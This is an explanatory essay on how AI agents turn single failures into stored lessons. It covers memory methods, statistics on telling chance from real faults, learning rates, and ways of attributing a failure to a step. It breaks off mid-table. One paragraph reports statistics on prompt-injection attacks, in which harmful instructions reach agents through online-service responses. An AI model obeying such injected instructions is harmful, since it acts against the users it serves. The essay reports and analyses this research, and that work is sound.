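# How AI agents should decide which lessons not to draw from a single failure

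## How an agent turns a failure into a lesson

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as opening a web page or running a command. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next, and continues until it declares the task finished or reaches a step limit. The prompts, tools, parsers and guards around the model make up the agent's harness. Since 2023, researchers have tried to make these agents improve with use, mostly by having them write notes after one run and read them before the next.

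A lesson is a change that an agent keeps after a run because of what happened in that run. It can be a sentence in a file, an edit to code, or an adjustment to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A failure gives an agent more reason to change something than a success does, but a single failure is weak evidence, and a wrong lesson drawn from it can affect later runs.

### The loop in a small example

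*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) introduces test tasks small enough to show every part of this process. In one, an agent exports the night's sales records to a storage area for reports. It can use either of two tools, Ellery and Zanric, which do the same job by different routes at the same cost. The log shows that Ellery succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and Zanric in 145 of its last 240. Whenever an export fails, someone has to re-run it by hand. On the latest run, the agent chose Ellery and got back "ERROR 503: upstream temporarily unavailable".

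In this run, the error message shows that the export failed, but in many tasks the outcome has to be judged. The best way to judge it is with a verifier, a check outside the agent's own judgement, such as a test or the state of a database. Where no verifier exists, designers often have a language model read the record and label it a success or a failure. These labels can be wrong. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared its model's labels with the true outcomes on a set of online shopping tasks and found that 72.7% were correct.

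Next, a model, usually the one that did the task, receives the record of the run and an instruction to extract something useful. The agent saves the notes it writes in a memory store, which is text it can read in later sessions. Before the next run, the harness retrieves some or all of that text, often the notes from the most similar past task, and adds it to the model's context. The model then uses the notes when making its choice, and the outcome of that run informs the next notes.

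Noting "use Zanric first" after the 503 would lead to more manual re-runs. In the log, Ellery fails on about one night in six and Zanric on about two in five, so a year of exports would need about 58 manual re-runs with Ellery and about 144 with Zanric. Models do sometimes make this mistake. Nakayashiki found that after a chance failure of the better tool, models named the worse tool for 11.6% of next runs when shown a lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% when shown an irrelevant note.

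### Where a lesson can live

The same 503 could leave its mark in four places, which differ in how long the change lasts and how much it touches.

| Place | What the export lesson would look like | How long it acts | How widely it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current session | A remark in the transcript that Ellery has just failed | Until the session ends | The rest of that session |
| Memory store | A saved note about Ellery and 503 errors | Until an agent or a person edits or deletes it | Later sessions that load the note |
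| Shared instructions or harness | A standing rule in the system prompt (the text that opens every session), or code that sends exports through Zanric | Until a developer or a program changes it | Every agent that runs on that harness |
| Weights | A trained tendency to switch tools after a 503 | Until further training alters it | Any task given to that version of the model |

A lesson that is reasonable in one row can be too risky further down. If the agent may try again the same night, using Zanric risks little and helps if Ellery's service is down. But writing the switch to Zanric into the harness commits every later export to a tool that fails two nights in five.

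Most of the published methods below store lessons as text and don't change the model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, give the usual reasons: people can read text, an agent can use it immediately, and several models can share it. These properties help when someone has to find and delete a bad note, though sharing also spreads the note to other models until it is deleted.

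### What four methods write after a failure

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) set the early pattern. Its agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a model reads the record of the attempt and the score, then writes a short reflection, which the agent reads before trying the same task again. The memory holds only a few reflections, usually one to three. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, this agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts.

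One of the paper's printed examples shows that an agent's written diagnosis can be a poor match for what happened. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2, where there was no lamp, and tried twice to switch the lamp on from there. In its reflection it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, switched on the lamp and succeeded, probably because another line of the reflection noted where the lamp was. The agent didn't follow its own lesson about search order, and the lesson did no harm because the reflection was used only to retry the same task. In a lasting store, it could have influenced the agent on tasks where the order did matter.

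Shinn and colleagues also found that reflection can lower performance when the agent has no proper check on the outcome. On fifty hard programming problems, an agent that reflected but ran no tests solved 52%, while the plain model solved 60%. The agent couldn't tell whether its code was already right, so it kept editing and introduced errors.

A year later, *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) moved from retrying one task to reusing routines across many. In the version that learns as it works, a model judges each finished run, and the agent extracts workflows only from runs judged successful. A failed run therefore adds nothing to memory unless the judge mistakes it for a success. A workflow is a short routine with the particulars removed, so that "dry cat food" becomes a slot for any product name. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites, this agent succeeded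 in 35.5% of tasks, against 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written routines. In the export example, storing nothing after the 503 happens to be right, but the agent would also store nothing if Ellery had broken for good.

In ReasoningBank, Ouyang and colleagues draw lessons from failed runs as well as successful ones. The model gets one writing instruction for runs labeled successes and another for runs labeled failures. It writes at most three items per run, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The system stores these items without merging or pruning them, and for a new task it retrieves the items from the most similar past task. On the shopping tasks, the success rate was 39.0% with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Adding failed runs to Agent Workflow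 Memory, which has no separate way to handle them, lowered its success rate from 44.4% to 42.2%.

In the released code's failure instruction, which Nakayashiki reprints with two small changes, the model must first "reflect and think why the trajectory failed" (a trajectory is the record of a run's steps). It must then summarize lessons or "strategies to prevent the failure in the future", with a preference for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". The instruction allows at most three items and does not mention the option of writing none.

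This question presupposes that something in the run went wrong in a way that a different action would prevent. After the 503, a truthful answer might be that a service was briefly unavailable and that nothing the agent knew beforehand favoured another choice. Some models do answer this way, but only by rejecting the question's premise. Nakayashiki reads the wording the same way and suggests it as one explanation for why agents turn chance events into lessons, but did not test the wording on its own.

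The benefit of these stores is also less settled than the first results suggested. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank with a newer model. Without a memory, that model did about as well on WebArena as the older agents had done with one. In the benchmark's usual task order, ReasoningBank added 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant over three runs. When the tasks were shuffled, the agent did 4.5 points worse with ReasoningBank than with no memory. Results also varied more from run to run. On 180 tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, the gap between the best and worst of three identical runs grew from 4.4 points to 7.8, as one would expect if early luck shapes the notes and the notes shape later runs. Ye and colleagues also found repeated advice in the notes to use programming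 interfaces, which sounded sensible but which no later run could follow, because the agent could only operate a browser.

Agentic Context Engineering divides the work among three roles, all played by the same model in the main experiments. A Generator attempts the task. A Reflector reviews the record and draws lessons from both successes and errors. A Curator turns the lessons into short, separate entries, such as a strategy or a common failure mode, and ordinary code merges them into the existing text. Zhang and colleagues keep the entries separate because a model that repeatedly rewrites its whole memory tends to lose detail. Each entry has counters for how often the Generator has marked it helpful or harmful, so a failure can both add a new entry and raise the harmful count of an old one that misled the agent. Reflexion and ReasoningBank don't keep such counts. But the marks depend on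 the model's own reading of the run, so an agent that misjudges why it failed can mark the wrong entry as harmful.

### Memory in current products

Developers who build on Claude can give it a directory of files that persists between sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Memory tool*, the agent looks through the directory before it starts a task and can create, edit, rename and delete files there. The agent has a standing instruction to record its "status / progress / thoughts" as it works. That instruction sets no standard of evidence for what to record, although a developer can add one. Anthropic also suggests deleting files that no session has opened for a long time. This removes forgotten notes, but a false lesson about a nightly export would remain because the agent opens that file every night.

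Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service, has built-in memory. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* uses it to help agents remember common issues in document checks, and reports that the checks run 30% faster.

In May 2026 the service gained a second stage, "dreaming", as a research preview. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled job that searches past sessions and memory stores for patterns, including recurring mistakes. This is a form of consolidation, which means rewriting the records of many runs into fewer, more general lessons. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Dreams*, one dream reads a single memory store and between 1 and 100 session transcripts. It then writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing stale or contradicted entries. The old store is unchanged, so a developer can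 compare the two and discard the new one. Developers can also apply the updates without review.

Reviewing in batches could help with the export problem. A hundred nights with Ellery would contain about sixteen failures, so a single 503 would look ordinary. The documentation does not specify how a dream weighs one failure against many successes. Its sample request includes the instruction "ignore one-off debugging notes", which tells the dream not to learn from some single events, but the developer has to think of adding it.

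According to Anthropic, Harvey, which uses these agents for legal drafting, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its tests when the agents remembered workarounds for file types and patterns specific to particular tools. A note about Ellery would be a lesson of this kind, and very useful if the quirk is real.

### False lessons and missed lessons

Suppose the export agent saves the note "Ellery is unreliable, use Zanric first". It could be wrong in three ways.

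A failure may be due to chance. A chance failure is a failure of a sound decision that gives almost no evidence about whether the decision should change. Choosing Ellery was sound, even though its record shows that it fails about one night in six. A lasting change made after a chance failure is a false lesson.

The note may also name the wrong cause. For example, the reporting bucket might go down for maintenance at the hour the export starts. Both tools write to that bucket, so switching tools wouldn't fix the export, but starting it an hour later would. The mug and the lamp are a milder case of the same mistake.

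An agent can also identify the right cause but overgeneralize, which means applying the lesson to cases that the evidence behind it does not cover. A lesson's scope is the set of situations in which it should apply, and a well-written lesson states that scope as a precondition. If Ellery's service closes for maintenance on the first of each month, "use Zanric on the first" is a good lesson. An agent that instead learns "use Zanric first" gives up the better tool on all the other nights.

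An agent can also miss a lesson by making no lasting change after a diagnostic failure. A failure is diagnostic if it reveals a fault or a change in the world that will cause the same failure again. For example, the 503 would be diagnostic if it was the first sign that the provider was retiring the Ellery route. An agent that attributed every 503 to bad luck would keep calling a tool that no longer worked, and someone would have to re-run the export by hand every morning.

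All of these stories can leave the same record, a single log line with one error message. A failed run is ambiguous when its record fits several explanations that call for different changes, or for none. In Nakayashiki's sample log, a sentence describing failures as independent one-off events removes most of the doubt, but half of the study's 256 test worlds leave that sentence out. Without it, an agent with a stricter standard for writing lessons will store fewer false ones but miss more true ones. To reduce both errors, it needs more evidence than the one failure supplies.

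## Judging whether the failure was more than chance

Before an agent looks for the cause of a failure, it has to judge whether the failure was more than chance. If a tool normally fails one night in six, the agent should usually carry on after a single failure. To distinguish a chance failure from the start of a real problem, the agent needs to know how often Ellery fails when nothing is wrong, how often a working tool breaks, and how badly a broken one performs.

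### What one more failure adds

The simplest method is to update the tally. Ellery had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs, or 84.2%. One more failure lowers that to 202 of 241, or 83.8%, compared with Zanric's 60.4%. By this method, Ellery would have to fail 95 nights in a row before its success rate dropped below Zanric's.

No operator would wait three months for the tally to react. It is slow because it treats Ellery's success rate as fixed, so a run from eight months ago counts as much as last night's. A better calculation has to allow for the possibility that Ellery has broken.

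In the following illustration, only the two success rates come from Nakayashiki's sample log. Suppose that before the first failure there was a 2% chance that Ellery had broken, and that a broken Ellery stays broken and succeeds only 10% of the time. A broken Ellery fails on 90% of nights and a healthy one on 15.8%, so a failure is 5.7 times as likely if Ellery is broken. By Bayes' rule, each failure multiplies the odds that Ellery is broken by 5.7. The odds start at 2 to 98, or about 0.02, and one failure raises them to about 0.12, a probability of 10%.

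| Failures in a row | Probability that Ellery is broken | Ellery's chance of success on the next night |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 83% |
| 1 | 10% | 76% |
| 2 | 40% | 55% |
| 3 | 79% | 26% |

Switching to Zanric is better when Ellery's chance of success falls below Zanric's 60.4%. If p is the probability that Ellery is broken, Ellery's chance of success is 0.842 × (1 − p) + 0.10 × p, which is below 0.604 when p is above about 32%. The agent should therefore stay with Ellery after one failure and use Zanric after two.

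The result depends heavily on the 2% starting probability of a breakdown. If it were 0.1%, the agent should wait for a fourth failure, and if it were above about 8%, a single failure would justify switching. The content of the error also matters, because a healthy tool almost never returns a message that its route has been retired, so one such message could outweigh several 503s. The calculation also counts the harm of every failure as one manual re-run, so the threshold should be lower if a failure could do serious damage.

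Using Zanric tomorrow is a much smaller step than saving a rule to use it from now on. Even when Ellery is working normally, it fails twice in a row about once every 46 nights on average. An agent that wrote a permanent rule whenever that happened would probably abandon the better tool within a few months, even though nothing was wrong with it. Because the agent would no longer run Ellery, it would also stop collecting the evidence that could correct the mistake. In the illustration, one success after the first failure lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 1.4%.

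### Common causes, special causes and the cost of correcting

Manufacturers faced this problem a century ago. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern control chart in May 1924, as Georgantzas and Orsini recount in *Tampering Dynamics*. Shewhart distinguished chance causes of variation, which are part of the process itself, from assignable causes, which someone can trace and remove. The management theorist W. Edwards Deming later renamed them common and special causes. Georgantzas and Orsini estimate that common causes produce 80 to 90% of the variation in products and services.

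A control chart plots results over time, with limits usually set three standard deviations from the average. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a special cause. Over 30 nights, a healthy Ellery should fail 4.75 times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0, so anything up to ten failures is within the limits. If Ellery broke at the start of the month, the eleventh failure would cross the upper limit on about the twelfth night. The Bayesian calculation reacts on the second night, but only because it includes an assumption about how a broken Ellery behaves. A chart is slower but doesn't require that assumption, so it is useful when nobody can list the ways a tool might break.

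The distinction also affects what to fix. Ellery's usual failure rate comes from common causes, so lowering it means changing the process, for example by adding an automatic retry. The evidence for that change is the whole log of 240 runs, to which last night's failure adds almost nothing.

Deming called it tampering when someone reacts to common-cause variation as if it had a special cause. He showed the harm with an experiment credited to the statistician Lloyd Nelson, in which an operator drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a target on a sheet of paper. Each marble rolls a little and stops in a slightly different place near the target. Leaving the funnel alone produces the tightest cluster, and moving it after every drop to compensate for the last miss doubles the variance.

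The doubling follows from a short calculation along one line through the target. Let the target be at 0, the funnel at f, and the random error of a drop be e, with mean zero and variance σ². The marble stops at f + e. If the funnel stays at 0, the variance of the stopping points is σ². The correcting operator moves the funnel back by the whole miss, from f to f − (f + e) = −e. The next marble, with a new error e′, stops at e′ − e, because the correction leaves the new error intact and adds the old one with its sign reversed. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ².

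Smaller corrections do less harm. If the operator moves the funnel by a fraction k of each miss, the variance settles at 2σ² / (2 − k). Full correction, k = 1, gives 2σ² again, while correcting by a tenth adds only about 5% to σ². But smaller corrections also take longer to fix a real shift. If someone knocks the stand sideways, full correction removes the average error by the next drop, while correcting by a tenth leaves 35% of it after ten drops.

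The funnel experiment's result depends on a process that stays put between drops. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, points out that the conditions in which adjustment increases variance seldom occur in continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that an agent should leave everything alone.

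AI systems that revise themselves can overcorrect in a similar way. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote its own prompt for detecting symptoms in patient records. The share of true cases it caught swung between 100% and zero from one revision to the next. The swings were worst for the rarest symptom, present in 3% of cases, because each revision had few positive examples to go on. Adding a second agent to steer the revisions made the swings larger. Letting the process finish and then picking the best past version prevented the collapse in detection. The parallel is loose, since the system was optimizing its prompt on medical data rather than learning from single failures.

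### How fast to learn under noise and change

The fraction k in the funnel example corresponds to what psychologists and neuroscientists call a learning rate, which is how far a new outcome moves an estimate. After 240 runs, the plain tally has a learning rate of 1/241, and an agent that drops a tool after any failure behaves as if its learning rate were close to 1. The best learning rate depends on what causes the surprising outcomes.

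Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, start from a standard formula for the best rate when outcomes and changes both follow bell curves:

α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here α is the learning rate, w is the learner's uncertainty about the current value, v is the variance of real changes from one trial to the next (volatility), and s is the variance of the noise in each outcome (stochasticity). Higher volatility raises α because old evidence goes out of date, while more noise lowers it because each outcome is weaker evidence of the underlying value. For example, with s = 1 and v = 0.01, the learning rate settles at about 0.10. Raising v to 1 increases it to 0.62, while raising s to 4 and keeping v at 0.01 reduces it to 0.05.

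Change and noise both make outcomes less predictable, so a learner can't tell from one surprise which of them it faces and needs a sequence of outcomes. Piray and Daw show that real change makes neighbouring outcomes more alike, while noise makes them less so. In the export log, 38 failures scattered over eight months would suggest noise, and 38 failures on consecutive nights would suggest an outage that has since ended. Both histories have 202 successes in 240 runs, so an agent that keeps only totals, and not the order of outcomes, can't distinguish them.

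People seem to give new outcomes more weight when the odds are changing, as they should. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) had 18 people repeatedly choose between a blue and a green rectangle. In a stable phase, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a changing phase, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Participants' learning rates, meaning how much weight they gave new outcomes, were higher in the changing phase and close to those of an ideal Bayesian learner. This result depends on the analysis. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* estimated a separate learning rate for each trial and found no significant difference between the phases, possibly because the phases had unequal numbers of trials.

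Larger experiments that vary noise and change separately give firmer support. In Fang and Piray's *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (2026), 2,532 people moved a bucket to catch coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movement was the real change, and the wind that blew the coins off course was the noise. On average, people learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger. Another 723 people showed the same pattern in tasks where each outcome was either a success or a failure, as it is for the export agent.

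The averages hid two opposite mistakes. Fang and Piray classified 349 people as blind to noise. These people learned faster when the wind got stronger, as though the bird had moved. Another 315 were blind to change and learned more slowly when the bird moved more. In this account, a learner that cannot represent noise must explain every surprise as a change, and one that cannot represent change must explain every surprise as noise. The first type would store many false lessons, and the second would miss true ones.

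### How models react to the latest outcome

Language models don't all behave the same way in experiments with repeated choices. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) reports an experiment in which people and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose between two options for 100 rounds and saw the payoffs of both after each round. On average, the models picked the option that had done better in the previous round in 78 to 91% of choices, depending on the model and how it received its history. People did so in 67%. The models' bias toward the latest result remained when the prompt listed every past outcome, although they could then have worked out the averages.

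The reaction was also brief. In one task, the risky option usually gained 1 point but lost 10 in a tenth of rounds. After a loss, the models mostly avoided that option for one round, then nearly returned to their old choices in the next.

Other models hardly react to losses. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets that each gave a reward 25% of the time. At the least random setting, the models switched after only 3 to 9% of losses. Switching more often wouldn't have helped, because neither planet was better. But the odds never changed during a game, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models would leave a planet that stopped giving rewards. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) reversed the odds partway through a game. Its lowest-scoring models failed to adapt, while most models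 tended to stay after a win and switch after a loss.

An agent can react strongly to bad outcomes and still play well. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a card game in which the decks with the larger immediate rewards lose money in the long run. All five did better than people. In the fitted results, they relied more on accumulated past outcomes than people did, and four of the five also reacted more strongly to penalties.

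A single error can be enough to show that a failure was more than chance if the task makes clear what the error means. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) used a task in which the correct responses reversed whenever a hidden context switched. Accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after a switch, but after that one error it rose to about 80% for models and above 90% for people. An agent that treated every isolated error as noise would have done much worse.

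### When a written lesson carries the luck forward

In Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment, the reaction to one bad result faded within a round or two, but a lesson in a memory store doesn't fade this way. In October 2026, Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* measured what happens when a model writes a lesson from a chance outcome and the lesson is read in a later session.

The experiment used 256 small test worlds. Each has a recurring job, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, and two tools that differ only in reliability. In the log, the better tool succeeds in 80 to 93% of runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%. Nakayashiki kept only worlds where one more result from either tool could not change which was better.

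In each world, a scripted agent made one run with either the better or the worse tool, and the script determined whether it succeeded or hit a temporary error. This separates the quality of the decision from its result. People often confuse the two when they judge past choices. A model then followed ReasoningBank's instructions to write a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model received the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first.

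Only the memory item in the prompt varied, so a difference in choices can be traced to it. In the matched condition, the item was the lesson written from the reported outcome. In the swapped condition, it was the lesson the same model had written when the same run ended the other way. In a third condition, it was a true but irrelevant fact about the job. Nakayashiki published the plan and code before the main run, which collected 90,084 valid answers from 11 model endpoints (models as served by particular providers).

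After the better tool failed by chance, models given the matched lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, as mentioned earlier. With either the swapped lesson or the irrelevant fact, they did so 0.4% of the time. The models could therefore read a log and a failure report correctly, but the added lesson misled some of them. When models read the same lesson written from a failure after a reported success, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time, so the lesson also needed a recent failure to take effect.

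The printed examples suggest how this happens. In one, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that when a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. That is reasonable advice during a run, but the later session applied it to the first choice of a new run and picked the worse tool. After a similar failure, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a different kind of lesson, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Nakayashiki did not measure how often each kind appears, so we can't tell from the examples whether most of the error comes from writing bad lessons or from applying decent ones too widely.

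The lesson's effect also depended on whether the log included a sentence stating that failures were independent. The effect was 4.2 percentage points in worlds with the sentence and 18.1 points in those without it. Switching is plainly an error when the sentence is present, but without it a model might reasonably suspect a current fault, and Nakayashiki calls these choices deviations from the log rather than errors. That suspicion would have to be fairly strong, because with Ellery's record and the breakdown assumed earlier, one failure justifies a switch only if the chance of a fault was already about 8%. The prompt described both tools as operational and the log as stable for months, and without the lesson the same models almost never switched.

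A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no such effect. Afterwards, models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the matched lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. This may be because the success instruction doesn't prompt models to say what went wrong, and the log still contains evidence against the worse tool. But the two situations differ in more than luck, because the scripted agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool.

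### Two changes to the writing instruction

Nakayashiki also tested two ways to make the lessons less sensitive to luck. The first was to add a note to ReasoningBank's instructions. Under the note, the writer must judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, must not treat one outcome by itself as evidence either way, and may make a new recommendation only if the decision was unsound. The second was to replace the separate success and failure instructions with a single neutral one, under which the writer must say so if nothing needs to change.

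Across all models, the note reduced how often models chose the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%, and the neutral instruction reduced it to 3.1%. The table shows the rates for each model.

| Model | ReasoningBank lesson | With the note | Neutral instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
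| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither change worked for every model. Mistral Large 4's results barely changed with either, and Grok 4.7 did better with the note than with the neutral instruction. A developer who tests a memory system with one model can't assume that the result holds for another. The neutral instruction differs from the original in both its neutral wording and its permission to change nothing, so the experiment doesn't show which of these led to the better result.

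Every failure in the study was a chance failure, so an instruction that made models ignore all failures would have scored perfectly. The note is risky because it permits a new recommendation only when the old decision was unsound. Suppose the provider retires the Ellery route overnight. Choosing Ellery the evening before was still sound given what the agent knew, so an agent that followed the note literally would not recommend Zanric, even after a failure that showed the Ellery route was gone. A safer version would also have the agent check whether the outcome gives new reason to think that the tool or its surroundings have changed.

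The study has other limits. In each session, the model read one lesson, once, about a choice between two tools, with an accurate log available. Real agents often have no such log, and they read many lessons that may reinforce or contradict one another. The same model wrote and read each lesson, so the differences between models could come from either the writing or the reading.

Nakayashiki proposes next testing a memory item that records the failure without interpretation or advice. For the export agent, this could be one dated line with the tool's name and the error. The line wouldn't commit the agent to any action the next night, but if Ellery failed again, the agent would know that it was the second failure in a row.

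## Finding which step caused the failure

An agent that gets repeated 503s can conclude that Ellery has probably broken. In many failures, though, the agent has to search its own run for the cause, which is hard because a run can have dozens of steps and only one outcome. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, call this the credit assignment problem: how to divide credit or blame for an outcome among the steps that led to it.

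Suppose one night the export finishes, but sales made after 7 p.m. are missing from the file. The run had four steps. The agent read the job's settings, chose the time window, called Ellery with that window and sent a confirmation. In step 2 it ended the window at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York, where the shops are. Step 3 produced the incomplete file and step 4 wrongly confirmed it, but the mistake to fix is the end time chosen in step 2.

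### How training spreads blame

One common way to train agents makes no attempt to find the faulty step. In group-relative reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each run's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward of this run − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight runs succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each successful run gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failed run gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. In the basic version of the method, every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote during a run gets that run's advantage. In a failed export, the tokens for reading the settings and the tokens for choosing the wrong window all get the same −0.58.

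This does little harm to steps that every run shares. If all eight runs began by reading the settings, that step gets two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which add up to zero. The problem is sound steps that happen to appear only in failed runs. Suppose only one run looked up the shops' time zone, which was sensible, and that run then failed because of a 503 error. The lookup gets −0.58 with nothing to offset it, so the model becomes a little less likely to do it again.

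Most such accidents average out over thousands of runs. An agent that writes a lesson after one failed run has no other runs to average over, so it needs another way to identify the faulty step.

### What counts as a cause

The usual test is the but-for test, familiar from law, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. With the right time window, the file would have been complete, so the choice in step 2 is a but-for cause of the missing sales.

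The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two faults were each enough to cause the failure. Suppose the agent tries to log in with an expired password on a night when the reporting bucket is down for maintenance. The export would still have failed if only one of these faults had been fixed, so by the but-for test neither fault caused the failure. An agent that relied on the test would learn nothing from either one.

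Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition of actual causation fixes this by letting the test change other conditions first. If the bucket had been up, the export would have failed with the expired password and succeeded with a valid one, so the password counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, with a valid password, the maintenance counts as a cause too. The definition restricts which conditions can be changed. Roughly, the fault being tested must still produce the failure under the changed conditions, so that something that played no part isn't counted as a cause.

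An agent that changes one thing at a time can miss both faults, so it has to try some changes in pairs.

### Naming the step from a transcript

Failure attribution means identifying which step or component caused a run to fail. The simplest way is to give a model the transcript and ask it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When, with failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. They applied this but-for test by reading the logs, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of cases. In 2025 the best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

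Later steps often look worse than the one that caused the failure. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and made further mistakes while trying to recover. The failed recoveries were more conspicuous than the original click, which was small and plausible, so a judge that looks for the worst-looking step will tend to choose one that came after the cause.

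A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), does not rely on annotators' judgement. It replays the first part of a successful run exactly, inserts a fault, and lets the run fail, so the faulty step is known. This method produced 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 1,251 of the text-only runs and on the original Who&When. The table shows how often each method's first choice was the marked step.

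| Method | Who&When, automatically built systems | Who&When, hand-built systems | Who&When Pro, text runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole transcript at once | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

ReCast is a small network trained to identify the faulty step from a language model's internal activations as the model processes the transcript. It scored 91.4% on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from the same benchmark. It did much worse on the original benchmark, for which it trained on a separate collection of failures.

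The high scores on inserted faults may not carry over to an agent's own mistakes. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier based on word frequencies was right on 65.7% of inserted failures, and GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1%. On failures that arose naturally, the classifier fell to 20.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%. Inserted faults therefore seem to leave traces in the wording that real ones lack. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because every coding failure in that test was inserted.

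The position of the labeled step can inflate scores too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that on a customer-service benchmark, always naming the last step matched the label in 67 to 96% of cases. Many of those agents had given up, which is by convention labeled at the end of the run.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based on a finished transcript can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They point to an earlier catalogue of failure types, which found that poor checking of results was also frequent in successful runs. Suppose the export agent skipped its file-size check on the night the sales went missing. Even after a careful reading, a judge might well blame the skipped check,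 but the agent may skip it every night, including nights when the export succeeds.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce also ran into this problem in their analysis of attacks on agents. The harmful instruction reached the agent in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of all the test tasks they could classify. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the benchmark's builders chose the tasks, rather than agents trusting such responses too much. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with an effect in either direction or none.

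### Running it again with one step changed

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause directly. It restores the run at some step, changes one thing, and runs the agent forward to see whether the outcome changes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives a procedure for agents whose choices are partly random:

1. Record exactly what the agent had in front of it at each step: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the messages so far.
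2. Pick a step, keep every earlier action as it was, and have the same model make that one decision again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, deciding all later steps afresh.
4. Score the outcome, repeat many times, and calculate the share of failures with a confidence interval.
5. Do the same for every other step, and compare.

Here is how this could work for the missing sales, with invented numbers and a simulated Ellery that always exports the window it receives.

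| Step decided again | Failures in 20 replays | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the settings | 6 | 15–52% |
| 2. Choose the time window | 7 | 18–57% |
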